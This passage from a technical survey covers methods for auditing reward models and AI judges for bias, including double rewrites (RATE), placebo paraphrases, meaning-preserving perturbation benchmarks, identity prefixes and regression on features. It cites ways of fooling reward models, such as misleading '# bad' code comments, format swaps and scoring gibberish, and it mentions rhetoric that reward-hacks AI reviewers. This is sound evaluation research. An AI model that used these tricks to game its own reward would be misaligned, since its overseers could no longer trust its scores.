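This rate ranged from 10% to 42% for the judges, which were all models from 2025 or earlier, and from 11% to 27% for the reward models. Attractive formatting reversed at least 20% of correct verdicts for every reward model, while citing authorities reversed at most 12%. Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. Two reward models were each right on about 83% of the unedited pairs, but their rates were 23% and 11%.

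The rate counts only changes from right to wrong, which can exaggerate a bias. For the reward model with 83% accuracy and a rate of 11%, the edits turned 288 correct verdicts into wrong ones, but also turned 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The filtering may explain some of these corrections, since it keeps pairs in which the better response is still recognisable. But many of the changes in both directions may just be reactions to new wording. The average lead of the better response fell only from 9.15 to 8.54 points, which combines the effects of removing a feature from one response and adding it to the other.

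The tests for gender and race bias have a different weakness. A template adds a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response and leaves the worse response unchanged. In the race test, one reward model reversed 55% of its correct rankings. But an irrelevant personal statement arguably makes an AI's answer worse, whichever group it names. Comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man" in the same response would separate the effect of gender from the effect of the odd opening.

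## Correcting for imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice

When a language model edits one feature of a response, it usually changes something else too. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only one feature of some film reviews, but it also corrected typos. The difference in score between an original and its rewrite then includes the effects of both the feature and the better spelling. Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to reverse the change, then compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so spelling no longer contributes to the difference.

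Rewriting a response twice can reveal such off-target changes without identifying them. If the first rewrite altered only the sentiment of a response, changing the sentiment back should restore the score. Reber and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, but the scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution.

### The estimator

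Let Re(y, 1) be the rewriter's version of response y with the feature, and Re(y, 0) its version without it. If the response had the feature to begin with, a single rewrite gives the estimate

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)),

whereas RATE uses

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

If the response lacked the feature, RATE uses

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The score of the version without the feature is always subtracted from the score of the version with it, so a positive result means the feature raises the score. The average over responses that originally had the feature estimates the ATT, and the average over the rest estimates the ATU. The two combine into the edit effect as before.

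The misspelled film review from the previous section shows the difference. Here the feature is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | yes | −5.6 |

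With one rewrite, the estimated effect of the vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which is the effect of the typos. With two rewrites, the estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The method can also remove much of the effect of a larger mistake. One response in HH-RLHF asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. Asked to make the sentiment more positive, GPT-4o also explained that Task Rabbit is a service that connects people who need help with tasks to those who can do them. It kept this explanation when it made the sentiment negative again. ArmoRM scored the original 0.077, the positive rewrite 0.108 and the negative rewrite 0.094. Comparing the original with the positive rewrite gives an effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment, most of which probably came from the added explanation. RATE compares the two rewrites, which both contain the explanation, and gives an effect of 0.014.

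### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the target feature W, properties Z that the rewriter never changes, such as topic and language, and properties ξ that it may change, such as spelling. They then assume that:

1. Each rewrite draws new values of ξ at random from the same distribution, whether it adds the feature or removes it.
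2. The score is a sum of two parts, f(X, W, Z) + g(X, ξ), so the off-target changes add or subtract the same amount whether or not the response has the feature.

The theorem also requires that the scores be bounded and that the responses be independent draws from a population in which some have the feature and some don't. RATE's estimates of the ATT, the ATU and the edit effect are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

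The core of the proof is short. Take a response that had the feature, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the off-target properties after one and two rewrites. Leaving out X and Z, which stay the same, RATE computes

[f(1) + g(ξ₂)] − [f(0) + g(ξ₁)].

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, g(ξ₁) and g(ξ₂) are equal on average. They cancel, leaving f(1) − f(0), the effect of the feature.

By the same algebra, a single rewrite estimates the effect for this response as f(1) − f(0) + g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁), where ξ₀ describes the original and ξ₁ a typical rewrite. The error, g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁), is the difference in reward due to spelling, tone and other such qualities. For a response that lacked the feature, the error has the opposite sign, because the rewrite is now the version with the feature. If the two groups are equally large and equally well spelled, these errors cancel in the overall edit effect, although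 the ATT and the ATU are still wrong. If only one group has typos, the errors don't cancel.

When responses are rewritten twice, each difference contains the random changes from two rewrites instead of one, so with few responses RATE's estimate may be less biased but more variable. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a rewriter adds a bold heading whenever it turns a plain answer into a list, and removes the heading whenever it turns the list back into plain text. The reward model gives one point for the heading and none for the bullets. RATE then estimates the effect of lists as one point, although their true effect is zero. Rewriting twice can't remove this error because the off-target change depends on the direction of the edit.

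This happens in the rewrites that Reber and colleagues print. In one, GPT-4o made a positive answer negative by changing what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE counts the entire difference between the two rewrites, 0.070, as the effect of sentiment, but if the original list was correct, the negative version was false as well as negative. Another rewrite changed a description of certain vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices".

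Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to make their counterfactual pairs, give an example in which length has the same problem. The short answer contains the phrase "improves cardiovascular health", while the long one contains "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification through resistance training". The long answer has more jargon, and shortening it would probably remove much of that jargon. RATE would then count the effect of jargon, which their study treats as a separate feature, as an effect of length.

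Even if the direction of a rewrite doesn't matter, the number of rewrites might. Suppose a rewriter adds a polite phrase every time it edits a response, and the reward model gives 0.2 points for each phrase. If the response started as plain text, the list has one such phrase and the restored plain version has two, so RATE underestimates the effect of lists by 0.2 points. If the response started as a list, RATE overestimates it by 0.2 points. These errors cancel only if the dataset contains equal numbers of responses that started as plain text and as lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues always strengthened the feature first, then reversed the edit, so an error of this kind would have affected all their pairs in the same direction.

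The additivity assumption fails if the reward model reacts to the feature differently after an off-target change. Suppose it gives one point for bullets in a response without typos but none for bullets in a response with typos, and half the responses in the audit distribution contain typos. The true edit effect is then 0.5. If the rewriter corrects every typo, whether it is adding or removing bullets, both versions in each of RATE's pairs are free of typos and the estimate is 1. Collecting more responses would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. An estimate of 1 might still be useful if the policy never makes typos, but it would describe the policy's responses rather than the audited ones.

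Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate. The method may work reasonably well when the assumptions are only roughly true, but experiments are needed to show how well it works in practice.

### Three experiments with artificial correlations

In the experiment with typos and initial vowels, Reber and colleagues scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. As they misspelled more words in the reviews that started with a vowel, both the naive and single-rewrite estimators made an initial vowel look increasingly harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

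The experiment that used a sentiment classifier as the reward model selected just over 9,000 reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. Unlike the naive estimator, both rewriting methods estimated the effect of length as near zero. As the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew, the single-rewrite estimate drifted somewhat further below zero, while RATE's did not.

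The last experiment tested helpfulness, a feature that should affect the reward model's score. It used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity, to measure the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score as helpful responses were made increasingly likely to be complex. The reward model stayed the same, so the estimated effect should have too. The naive estimate rose with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates. RATE's estimates were the more stable of the two.

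The experiments are strong evidence against the naive estimator, but only the typo experiment shows a large advantage of two rewrites over one. That experiment was also a favourable test for RATE. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it edits, as the theorem requires, and the initial vowel should have no effect whether or not the review contains typos, so additivity isn't a concern. None of the experiments includes an off-target change that depends on the direction of the rewrite, like the false statements about the criminal justice degree. They also don't check the estimated size of a nonzero effect, because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score.

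Other researchers can adapt this design to check their own rewriter. They would choose an off-target property they suspect the rewriter changes, select sets of responses in which that property is increasingly correlated with the feature, and see whether the estimate changes from set to set. If it does, the errors are not cancelling. A stable estimate is less conclusive, because an error that always accompanies the edit, like the bold heading, could be the same in every set.

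### Results for real reward models

RATE was tested on three real reward models (FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from NCSOFT). It estimated smaller effects than the naive estimator for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a larger effect for sentiment.

NCSOFT's model was designed to reduce the biases of FsfairX. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive estimator did, and suggested that the new model might penalise complexity. A developer relying on the naive estimator could have missed this side effect.

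Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" reported for reward models may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. Their printed examples give this some support, but also suggest another possible reason why RATE's estimates are small. The examples include eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, with ArmoRM's scores. Averaged over these eight, the effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. One original answer, about the history of shooting games, is casually written and begins without a capital letter. GPT-4o's longer version raised the score from 0.117 to 0.155, but shortening that version lowered it only to 0.147, possibly because the writing was still cleaner than the original.

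However, the shortened versions may also have kept some of the added material. One original list of the advantages of solid-state drives included the item "Smaller form factors available". After GPT-4o lengthened the list and shortened it again, the item read that these drives "come in smaller sizes than HDDs". If a shortened version is still longer and more informative than the original, RATE is comparing a long answer with a fairly long one and will underestimate the effect of length.

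The problem is worse for helpfulness, because a rewriter can remove information that it can't put back. One original response summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and GPT-4o's unhelpful version began "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o asked the user for more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. Comparing the original with the unhelpful version gives helpfulness an effect of 0.117. RATE gives −0.007, because it compares the two rewrites and neither is helpful.

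Seven of the eight printed HelpSteer responses for this feature were originally helpful. Averaged over those seven, the effect of helpfulness is 0.038 with one rewrite and about zero with two. In three of them, the second rewrite, which was meant to restore helpfulness, scored lower than the unhelpful first rewrite. Seven examples are too few to estimate the effect, but they show that RATE can also reduce an estimate by failing to restore the feature. An investigator using RATE should therefore read the first rewrite and also check that the second has the feature.

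Sentiment can have the opposite problem. One response in HH-RLHF was labeled negative, although it called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's positive version called it "wonderful", and the second rewrite called it "disappointing". A single rewrite compares "great" with "wonderful" and gives an effect of 0.002, while RATE compares "wonderful" with "disappointing" and gives 0.052. Both estimates may be accurate for the words they compare, but they measure changes of very different strength. This difference, which a yes-or-no label hides, may partly explain why sentiment had a larger effect under RATE.

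### Making two versions from one original

One alternative is to make both versions directly from the original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study AI judges that review scientific papers. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each rewrote 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference along six dimensions, such as how strongly a paper emphasises its evidence. For every dimension, each model made one version with more of the quality and another with less. Five language models then scored the papers. The table shows the average change in overall score relative to the original for four of the dimensions.

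| Dimension | More | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical formality | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Complexity of language | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Making the contributions more prominent raised the score by 0.192, but making them less prominent also raised it slightly, which suggests that rewriting itself helped. If Li and colleagues had made only the more prominent versions, they might have attributed the entire gain to prominence. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes any effect the two rewrites share.

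This design has two advantages over RATE. Both versions are one edit away from the original, so small changes don't accumulate in one of them. The rewriter also doesn't have to restore information that an earlier edit removed. In the anxiety example, it would write the helpful version from the original summary.

The design is harder to apply to a feature that is either present or absent. If a response is already a list, the instruction to make it a list requires no change. The rewriter may then return it with its typos intact, while correcting them in the version without a list. RATE avoids this problem by requiring every rewrite to change the feature, and Li and colleagues avoid it by choosing features that most papers could have more or less of.

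Wang and colleagues define their pairs as two rewrites of the same response, but they usually rewrite once and use the original as the version without the feature, which saves money. This is reasonable if the original lacks the feature. Across the 17 features they tested, between 0% and 33% of originals already had the feature. In those cases the edit changes little, so the measured effect is likely to be too small.

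With a single rewrite, the estimate also includes the effect of any general improvements the rewriter makes. To limit these, Wang and colleagues told the rewriter not to correct mistakes unless the edit required it. They also had GPT-5 mini grade how well each pair isolated the feature, and most pairs received 9 or 10 out of 10. But a pair with minor unnecessary changes can still receive a 9, so a small improvement that appears in nearly every rewrite could get high grades and still bias the average score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also uses single rewrites for training data and acknowledges that they only approximate true counterfactuals.

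### Using several rewriters

As another safeguard, Wang and colleagues use rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They found that the changes in score for individual responses were positively correlated between every pair of rewriters. The feature could explain this correlation, but so could all three rewriters correcting the same typos. Rewriting twice removes the effect of a shared habit like this. However, RATE does not protect against one rewriter's habit of adding a heading to every list, which a comparison with other rewriters could expose. The methods therefore work best together, although combining them requires more rewrites.

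Agreement between rewriters is also better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. In Li and colleagues' study, under the standard reviewing instructions, the scores of the two versions that differed in emphasis on evidence were 0.30 points apart when GPT-5.5 wrote the versions and 0.63 points apart when Opus 4.8 did. Opus may have changed the emphasis more, or it may have changed more of the text's other features. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and the average of the two results would not be the effect of either rewriter's edit.

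### Filters and placebo edits

Some methods try to reject bad rewrites before scoring them. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on length and formatting, discards a rewrite if it shares too few words or word pieces with the original. For structured subjects, it also discards any rewrite that doesn't keep all the numbers, which helps protect equations and test cases. These checks take little compute and catch large changes, but a rewrite that only replaced "able" with "unable" would pass both. If no rewrite of a response survives, the method records that response's sensitivity as zero. Zero may be a sensible default in training, but a diagnostic that used it would count the responses that are hardest to edit as evidence of no bias.

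A placebo edit measures the effect of rewording instead of trying to prevent it. Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, within half a percentage point where possible. When they re-examined a study that had found medical language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect from the targeted edit than from the placebo. The method can still detect a real bias, since it found clear evidence of gender bias when a model inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

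For a reward model, subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of the targeted edit gives

[R(edit) − R(original)] − [R(paraphrase) − R(original)] = R(edit) − R(paraphrase).

The original's score cancels out, so this method also compares two rewrites of one text. It works for features that are either present or absent, because the paraphrase doesn't have to change the feature. But the paraphrase must make the same off-target changes as the targeted edit, and matching the amount of changed text doesn't guarantee this. For example, a paraphrase of one sentence may leave typos elsewhere that the edit would correct.

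### Editing in both directions

He et al. criticise RATE and similar methods for a different reason. An investigator has to name the features in advance, and these may be too broad to describe what the reward model responds to. Each new example also needs new rewrites, which have to be scored. They use their own language model to generate more specific features, each of which should raise the score when added to the lower-scoring response and lower it when removed from the higher-scoring one.

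This requirement catches some off-target changes without a second rewrite. Correcting typos raises the score in both edits, which may help a false suggestion pass the first part of the test but makes the second part harder to pass. The bold heading that is added and removed along with a list would still let a false suggestion pass both parts.

Another difficulty is that a response may score higher than its rival partly because its exact wording happens to suit the reward model. Almost any rewording of either response would then tend to narrow the gap between their scores. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in their rewritten papers, where low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall. Some false suggestions could therefore pass He and colleagues' test in both directions. Applying a placebo paraphrase to the same two responses would show how often this happens.

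## Perturbation tests that keep the meaning fixed

In the last section, a paraphrase served as a placebo, to show how much of an edit's effect came from rewording alone. A perturbation test changes the wording or form while keeping the meaning, and measures the effect of that change without targeting any suspected feature. Turning a plain answer into a list may justify a different score, but a reworded answer with the same meaning should get the same verdict, so any change counts as a fault.

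Meaning-preserving perturbation tests count random effects of wording in full, whereas they largely cancel when an edit's effect is averaged across responses. If paraphrasing raised the scores of half the responses by a point and lowered the rest by a point, the average effect would be zero, but many comparisons between responses would give different results. However, a failed test often shows only that the reward model reacts to wording, not which wording it scores higher.

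### Twenty-eight ways to change a text

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They altered these examples in 28 ways, mostly borrowed from earlier tests of language systems, such as CheckList. In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the better response is "Dolphin and shark."

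| Group | Number | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | A template changes the text in a fixed way. | Putting spaces around punctuation: "Dolphin and shark ." |
| Naturalistic | 10 | A program imitates ordinary variation and noise. | Paraphrasing: "Shark and dolphin." |
| Domain-targeted | 9 | The edit suits only code, mathematics or safety prompts. | Shortening the variable names in a Python program |

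Even a harmless edit can justify a different score. One of the controlled transformations puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both responses. The result is ugly, and a reward model could fairly mark it down, but it should mark down both responses. Wu and colleagues therefore compare rankings instead of raw scores. If x′, y₁′ and y₂′ are the altered versions of a prompt and its two responses, they require that

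R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) exactly when R(x′, y₁′) > R(x′, y₂′).

This reasoning works best when both responses undergo the same edit, but a few of the transformations treat them differently. One coding test adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. The correct program is still better because comments don't affect how a program runs, but the edit is designed to lower its score and raise the faulty program's.

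The main result for each transformation is the drop in accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. This drop can be much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed. If accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, at least 14% of the verdicts have changed, but as many as 34% could have, with 24% going from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right.

### How ten leading models did

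Wu and colleagues took ten models from the top of RewardBench's rankings in December 2024. Seven were reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were language models trained to pick the better response.

Quotation marks and extra spaces lowered accuracy by at most two points. Paraphrasing lowered it more. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 75%, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, one of the language models trained to judge, fell from 92% to 82%.

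The most revealing test uses the math problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the same Skywork reward model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, and eight of the other nine models lost 2 to 19 points. Part of the original 95% evidently came from the box, an artifact like the word "nobody" in SNLI, so that score overstates how well the model checks mathematics.

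With the misleading comments, eight of the ten models chose the correct program less than half the time, and one fell from 96% to 10%. A model that could no longer tell the programs apart would score about 50%, so the model that scored 10% must have followed the comments in most cases. When "# bad" followed every line of both programs, nine of the ten models lost seven points or less. So comments generally did little harm unless they marked one program as good and the other as bad.

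Other low scores are harder to interpret. One transformation encodes the prompt in a simple cipher, explains how the cipher works, and leaves the responses in plain English. GRM-Llama3-8B's score fell from 92% to 28% under this transformation. But a model that can't decode the prompt has to score the responses without the question, so the test measures its ability to read ciphers as much as its sensitivity to the prompt's form.

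Of the seven reward models, the one most accurate on the original examples lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Even where the rankings held, the raw scores often changed a lot, which could matter in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from the scores themselves.

### Training for equal scores

If these failures have a common cause, training a reward model to resist one of them should help with the others. Wu and colleagues tried this with HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people had rated. They had a language model paraphrase each response y as ỹ, and trained a reward model to minimise

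[R(x, y) − s]² + α[R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ)]²,

where s is the human rating. The first term rewards accurate scores. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls the size of that penalty. The table compares this model with one trained on the first term alone.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy, standard → paraphrase-trained | Accuracy after transformations, standard → paraphrase-trained |
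|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases helped with edits the model had never seen. In the Chat category, the average drop under transformations other than paraphrasing shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. This suggests that much of the standard model's trouble came from a general reliance on exact wording and form. If the transformations had mainly made good responses worse, this training would probably have helped much less.

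The evidence is more mixed than that figure suggests. The new model was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate on the original examples, so it had less accuracy to lose. On safety prompts it was worse both before and after the transformations. In two categories, training on paraphrases hardly changed the drop caused by paraphrasing itself (from 6.6 to 6.4 points in Chat Hard, and from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning), which is odd if the model had simply learned to ignore wording. But its accuracy on transformed examples rose in three of the four categories. Language models that Wu and colleagues aligned with it also won up to 59% of comparisons against those aligned with the standard model, as judged by another language model. The lost accuracy on RewardBench may therefore have come partly from artifacts like the box.

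### Do the edits really keep the meaning?

Many of these edits do not strictly preserve meaning, and when they don't, a changed verdict may be correct. In one example from Wu and colleagues, deleting a random word turns "Common ocean animals include sharks" into "Common animals include sharks", which makes a different claim. In another, converting the text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

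Wu and colleagues accept that the naturalistic edits are not guaranteed to preserve meaning, but argue that reward models will encounter typos, mistranscriptions and paraphrases in use and should handle them. For back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion, they also required the new text to reach a minimum similarity to the original, as measured by a separate model, and they checked a small number of examples by hand. The similarity threshold is weak protection, since a text can lose a word that is crucial to its meaning and still score as very similar.

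Large drops also occur where the meaning cannot have changed. One transformation replaces Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е". A human reader sees the same text, but InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell from 88% to 53%. Swapping the format of two mathematical answers also changes neither answer. The objection that the edits alter the meaning therefore applies mainly to the paraphrases and the noisier edits, where it could account for part of the drop.

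Keeping the meaning fixed matters more when the two responses are nearly identical. *Reward Auditor* tested 26 reward models and judges on the chat examples in RM-Bench, using five perturbations of the prompts and five of the responses. Replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in the better response for 20 of them, including both models from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Typos in the prompt did so for 11. The paper concludes that reward models may rely more on matching words than on understanding. But the correct and wrong answers in RM-Bench can differ by a single term, such as "superposition" and "entanglement" in the answer about Schrödinger's cat. An imprecise synonym for that term could obscure the error the model should detect.

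*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts an edit as meaning-preserving if the responses keep their substantive content and people would still prefer the same one. This definition avoids arguments about exact synonymy. An investigator can ask people to judge the edited pairs, which is slower than computing a similarity score but directly checks the test's assumption that their preferences stay the same.

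*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares how rewording instructions affects AI judges and people. The researchers wrote five versions of each judge's instructions, such as asking whether a response is "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend", and gave the same versions to ten human annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human agreement across the versions was 0.80. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, reached 0.89 when given identical instructions repeatedly, but only 0.40 on average across the reworded versions (the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24). If the rewordings had changed the meaning, the human ratings should have diverged much more.

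The judges were more consistent on tasks with a clear criterion. Agreement was 0.69 when they rated whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, and 0.28 when they rated the overall quality of open-ended responses.

### Changing the instructions or the prompt

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input, because language models often sample their answers at random. In a perturbation test that ignores this, ordinary noise will look like an effect of the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that called an AI agent's behaviour unsafe under a rule containing "must not", and safe when the rule said "is prohibited from". The paper suggests that the judge had memorised verdicts that go with certain verbs. That may be right, but a single reversal can't establish it, since the judge's verdict might also have changed if it had been run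 again with the original rule.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of rewording an instruction from the noise in judges' answers. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each judge received each item under two differently worded instructions, and also received the same instruction twice. They calculated the effect of rewording as the rate of agreement between answers to the two wordings minus the rate of agreement between answers to the identical instructions.

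| Task | Average change in agreement due to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is factually correct | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 74% when it changed. A five-point scale allows small shifts in rating, but coherence still showed the largest effect when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories.

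Subtracting the noise can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording. If its verdicts already differ when the instructions are identical, rewording the instructions can't lower agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside results where agreement on identical instructions was below 90%. They also treated judges from the same company as related, since these probably share training data. With that correction, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than the two points they had chosen as a meaningful difference. Nobody independently checked that the instructions in each pair called for the same judgment, although there are only 40 pairs and the paper prints all the wordings.

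Reward models have no instructions to reword, but a test can reword the user's prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four answers in different styles to one prompt, wrote a new prompt to suit each answer, and paraphrased each new prompt twice. For example, one answer about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and another suits a community workshop for teenagers. A good reward model should rank a different answer first when the request changes and keep its ranking when only the wording changes, so the benchmark tests sensitivity and invariance on the same material.

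The best of 24 models picked the right answer out of four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For invariance, Zhou and Li count a success only if the model ranks the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. This standard is harsh because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and a tiny change in score can swap two answers that are almost tied for last place, which would rarely matter to anyone using the model. Requiring only that the top answer stay the same would be closer to what best-of-N sampling needs.

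### Identity prefixes

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested the effect of adding short statements such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man." to the start of responses, although the paper calls them query prefixes. The test is close to a feature edit because it targets a particular suspected bias. But the statements add nothing to an answer about, say, a legal problem, so the reward model's judgment should not depend on them.

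Auto-influence measures how often the reward model prefers each of two copies of the same response when the copies have different prefixes. An unbiased model would prefer each copy equally often. Cross-influence measures how much the model's accuracy changes, compared with its accuracy without prefixes, when the better response has one prefix and the worse response has another.

One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix in 99% of cases, "I am a man." to no prefix in 93%, and "I am a woman." to "I am a man." in 90%. The last comparison, which the gender test in JudgeBiasBench lacks, shows an effect of the stated gender itself. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse response cut accuracy from 79% to 61%. A reward model can strongly prefer a prefix and still lose little accuracy in this second test if the responses differ enough in quality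 to outweigh the prefix.

The training data seems to be the main source of this preference. Kumar and colleagues compared several language models before and after training them as reward models. The models preferred different prefixes before training, but all favoured "I am a woman" after training on Reddit data. On HH-RLHF, where an AI wrote the responses, the trained models generally preferred no prefix, perhaps because a personal statement looks out of place in an AI's answer.

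To reduce the effect of prefixes, Kumar and colleagues used a method similar to training on paraphrases. They made three copies of each training example, added random prefixes to the responses, and left the human preference unchanged. This greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on accuracy, with little loss on ordinary examples. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of racial ones, though less than training with racial prefixes did.

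### Fixed edits and the worst input

All of these tests apply a list of edits chosen in advance. Wu and colleagues did not tailor their edits to any particular model, and they expect that tailored edits would do more damage. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, acknowledges the same limit. A fixed list can be used to estimate how often a certain kind of rewording changes the verdict, but it cannot show how bad the worst rewording would be.

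*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for damaging paraphrases instead of applying fixed edits. It finds the words to which a response's score is most sensitive, has GPT-4o reword them, and repeats this until the reward model's preference reverses. A success proves that a damaging paraphrase exists, but not that ordinary writers would produce it. The two methods test different things, so a low failure rate on fixed edits is no evidence that a search would fail to find one.

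The search can also include nonsensical text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that text people recognise as gibberish can outscore GPT-5's answers on a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2.

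## Regressing scores on measured features

Regression uses responses that already exist, whereas edits, paraphrases and reworded prompts require someone to write new text. An investigator measures many features of each response, then finds the weights on those features, called reliance coefficients, that best reproduce the reward model's scores. If length has a coefficient of 0.5 points per hundred words, then among responses that match on every other measured feature, those that are a hundred words longer tend to score about half a point higher.

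A regression can estimate coefficients for dozens of features from one set of scored responses. But the investigator doesn't edit the responses, so the regression adjusts for other features only statistically, and only for those that were measured. A coefficient therefore describes an association and may differ from the effect of editing the feature.

### Measuring, centring and fitting

The procedure has four steps:

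1. Collect several responses to each prompt and score them all.
2. Measure the chosen features of each response. A program can count words or bullet points, a classifier can estimate politeness, and a language model can judge whether a response flatters the user.
3. Centre the data by subtracting from each score the average score for that prompt, and from each feature its average for that prompt.
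4. Choose the weights that minimise the squared differences between the centred scores and the weighted sum of the centred features.

Centring scores within each prompt matters because pairwise training leaves each prompt's overall score level arbitrary, and these levels vary a great deal. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lay between prompts, while human helpfulness ratings of the same responses had essentially none. All 17 scorers they tested also gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, though the human ratings barely differed. Without centring, a regression would attribute differences between prompts to features of the responses.

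Suppose two answers about exercise have 100 and 200 words and score 5 and 6, while two answers about taxes have 300 and 400 words and score 1 and 2. Within each prompt, an extra hundred words goes with one more point. A regression on all four answers without centring finds that an extra hundred words lowers the score by 1.4 points. Centring only the scores within each prompt gives a gain of 0.2 points, because this removes the difference in average score between the prompts but leaves the difference in average length. Centring both scores and lengths gives the correct gain of 1 point.

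The drawback of centring is that it removes any feature that is the same for all responses to a prompt, and most of the variance in a feature that depends mainly on the prompt. In HelpSteer2's training data, 64% of the variance in human complexity ratings lies between prompts, so centring leaves only about a third of it for the regression, whereas verbosity ratings lose almost none of their variance.

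### The reliance coefficient

Let Φ be the column of centred features for a response and R its centred score. The reliance coefficients are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where E is the average over the audit distribution. E[ΦR] records how each feature varies with the score, and E[ΦΦᵀ] records how the features vary with one another. Multiplying by the inverse stops a feature from getting credit for the others that accompany it. *Reward Bias Substitution* first defines g without centring, then gives the centred version, which stays the same if someone adds a constant to every score for a prompt.

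Suppose a reward model gives two points to an answer about exercise that covers all the main benefits and none to one that leaves some out. It ignores length. Four answers are available:

| Answer | Complete? | Hundreds of words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 |

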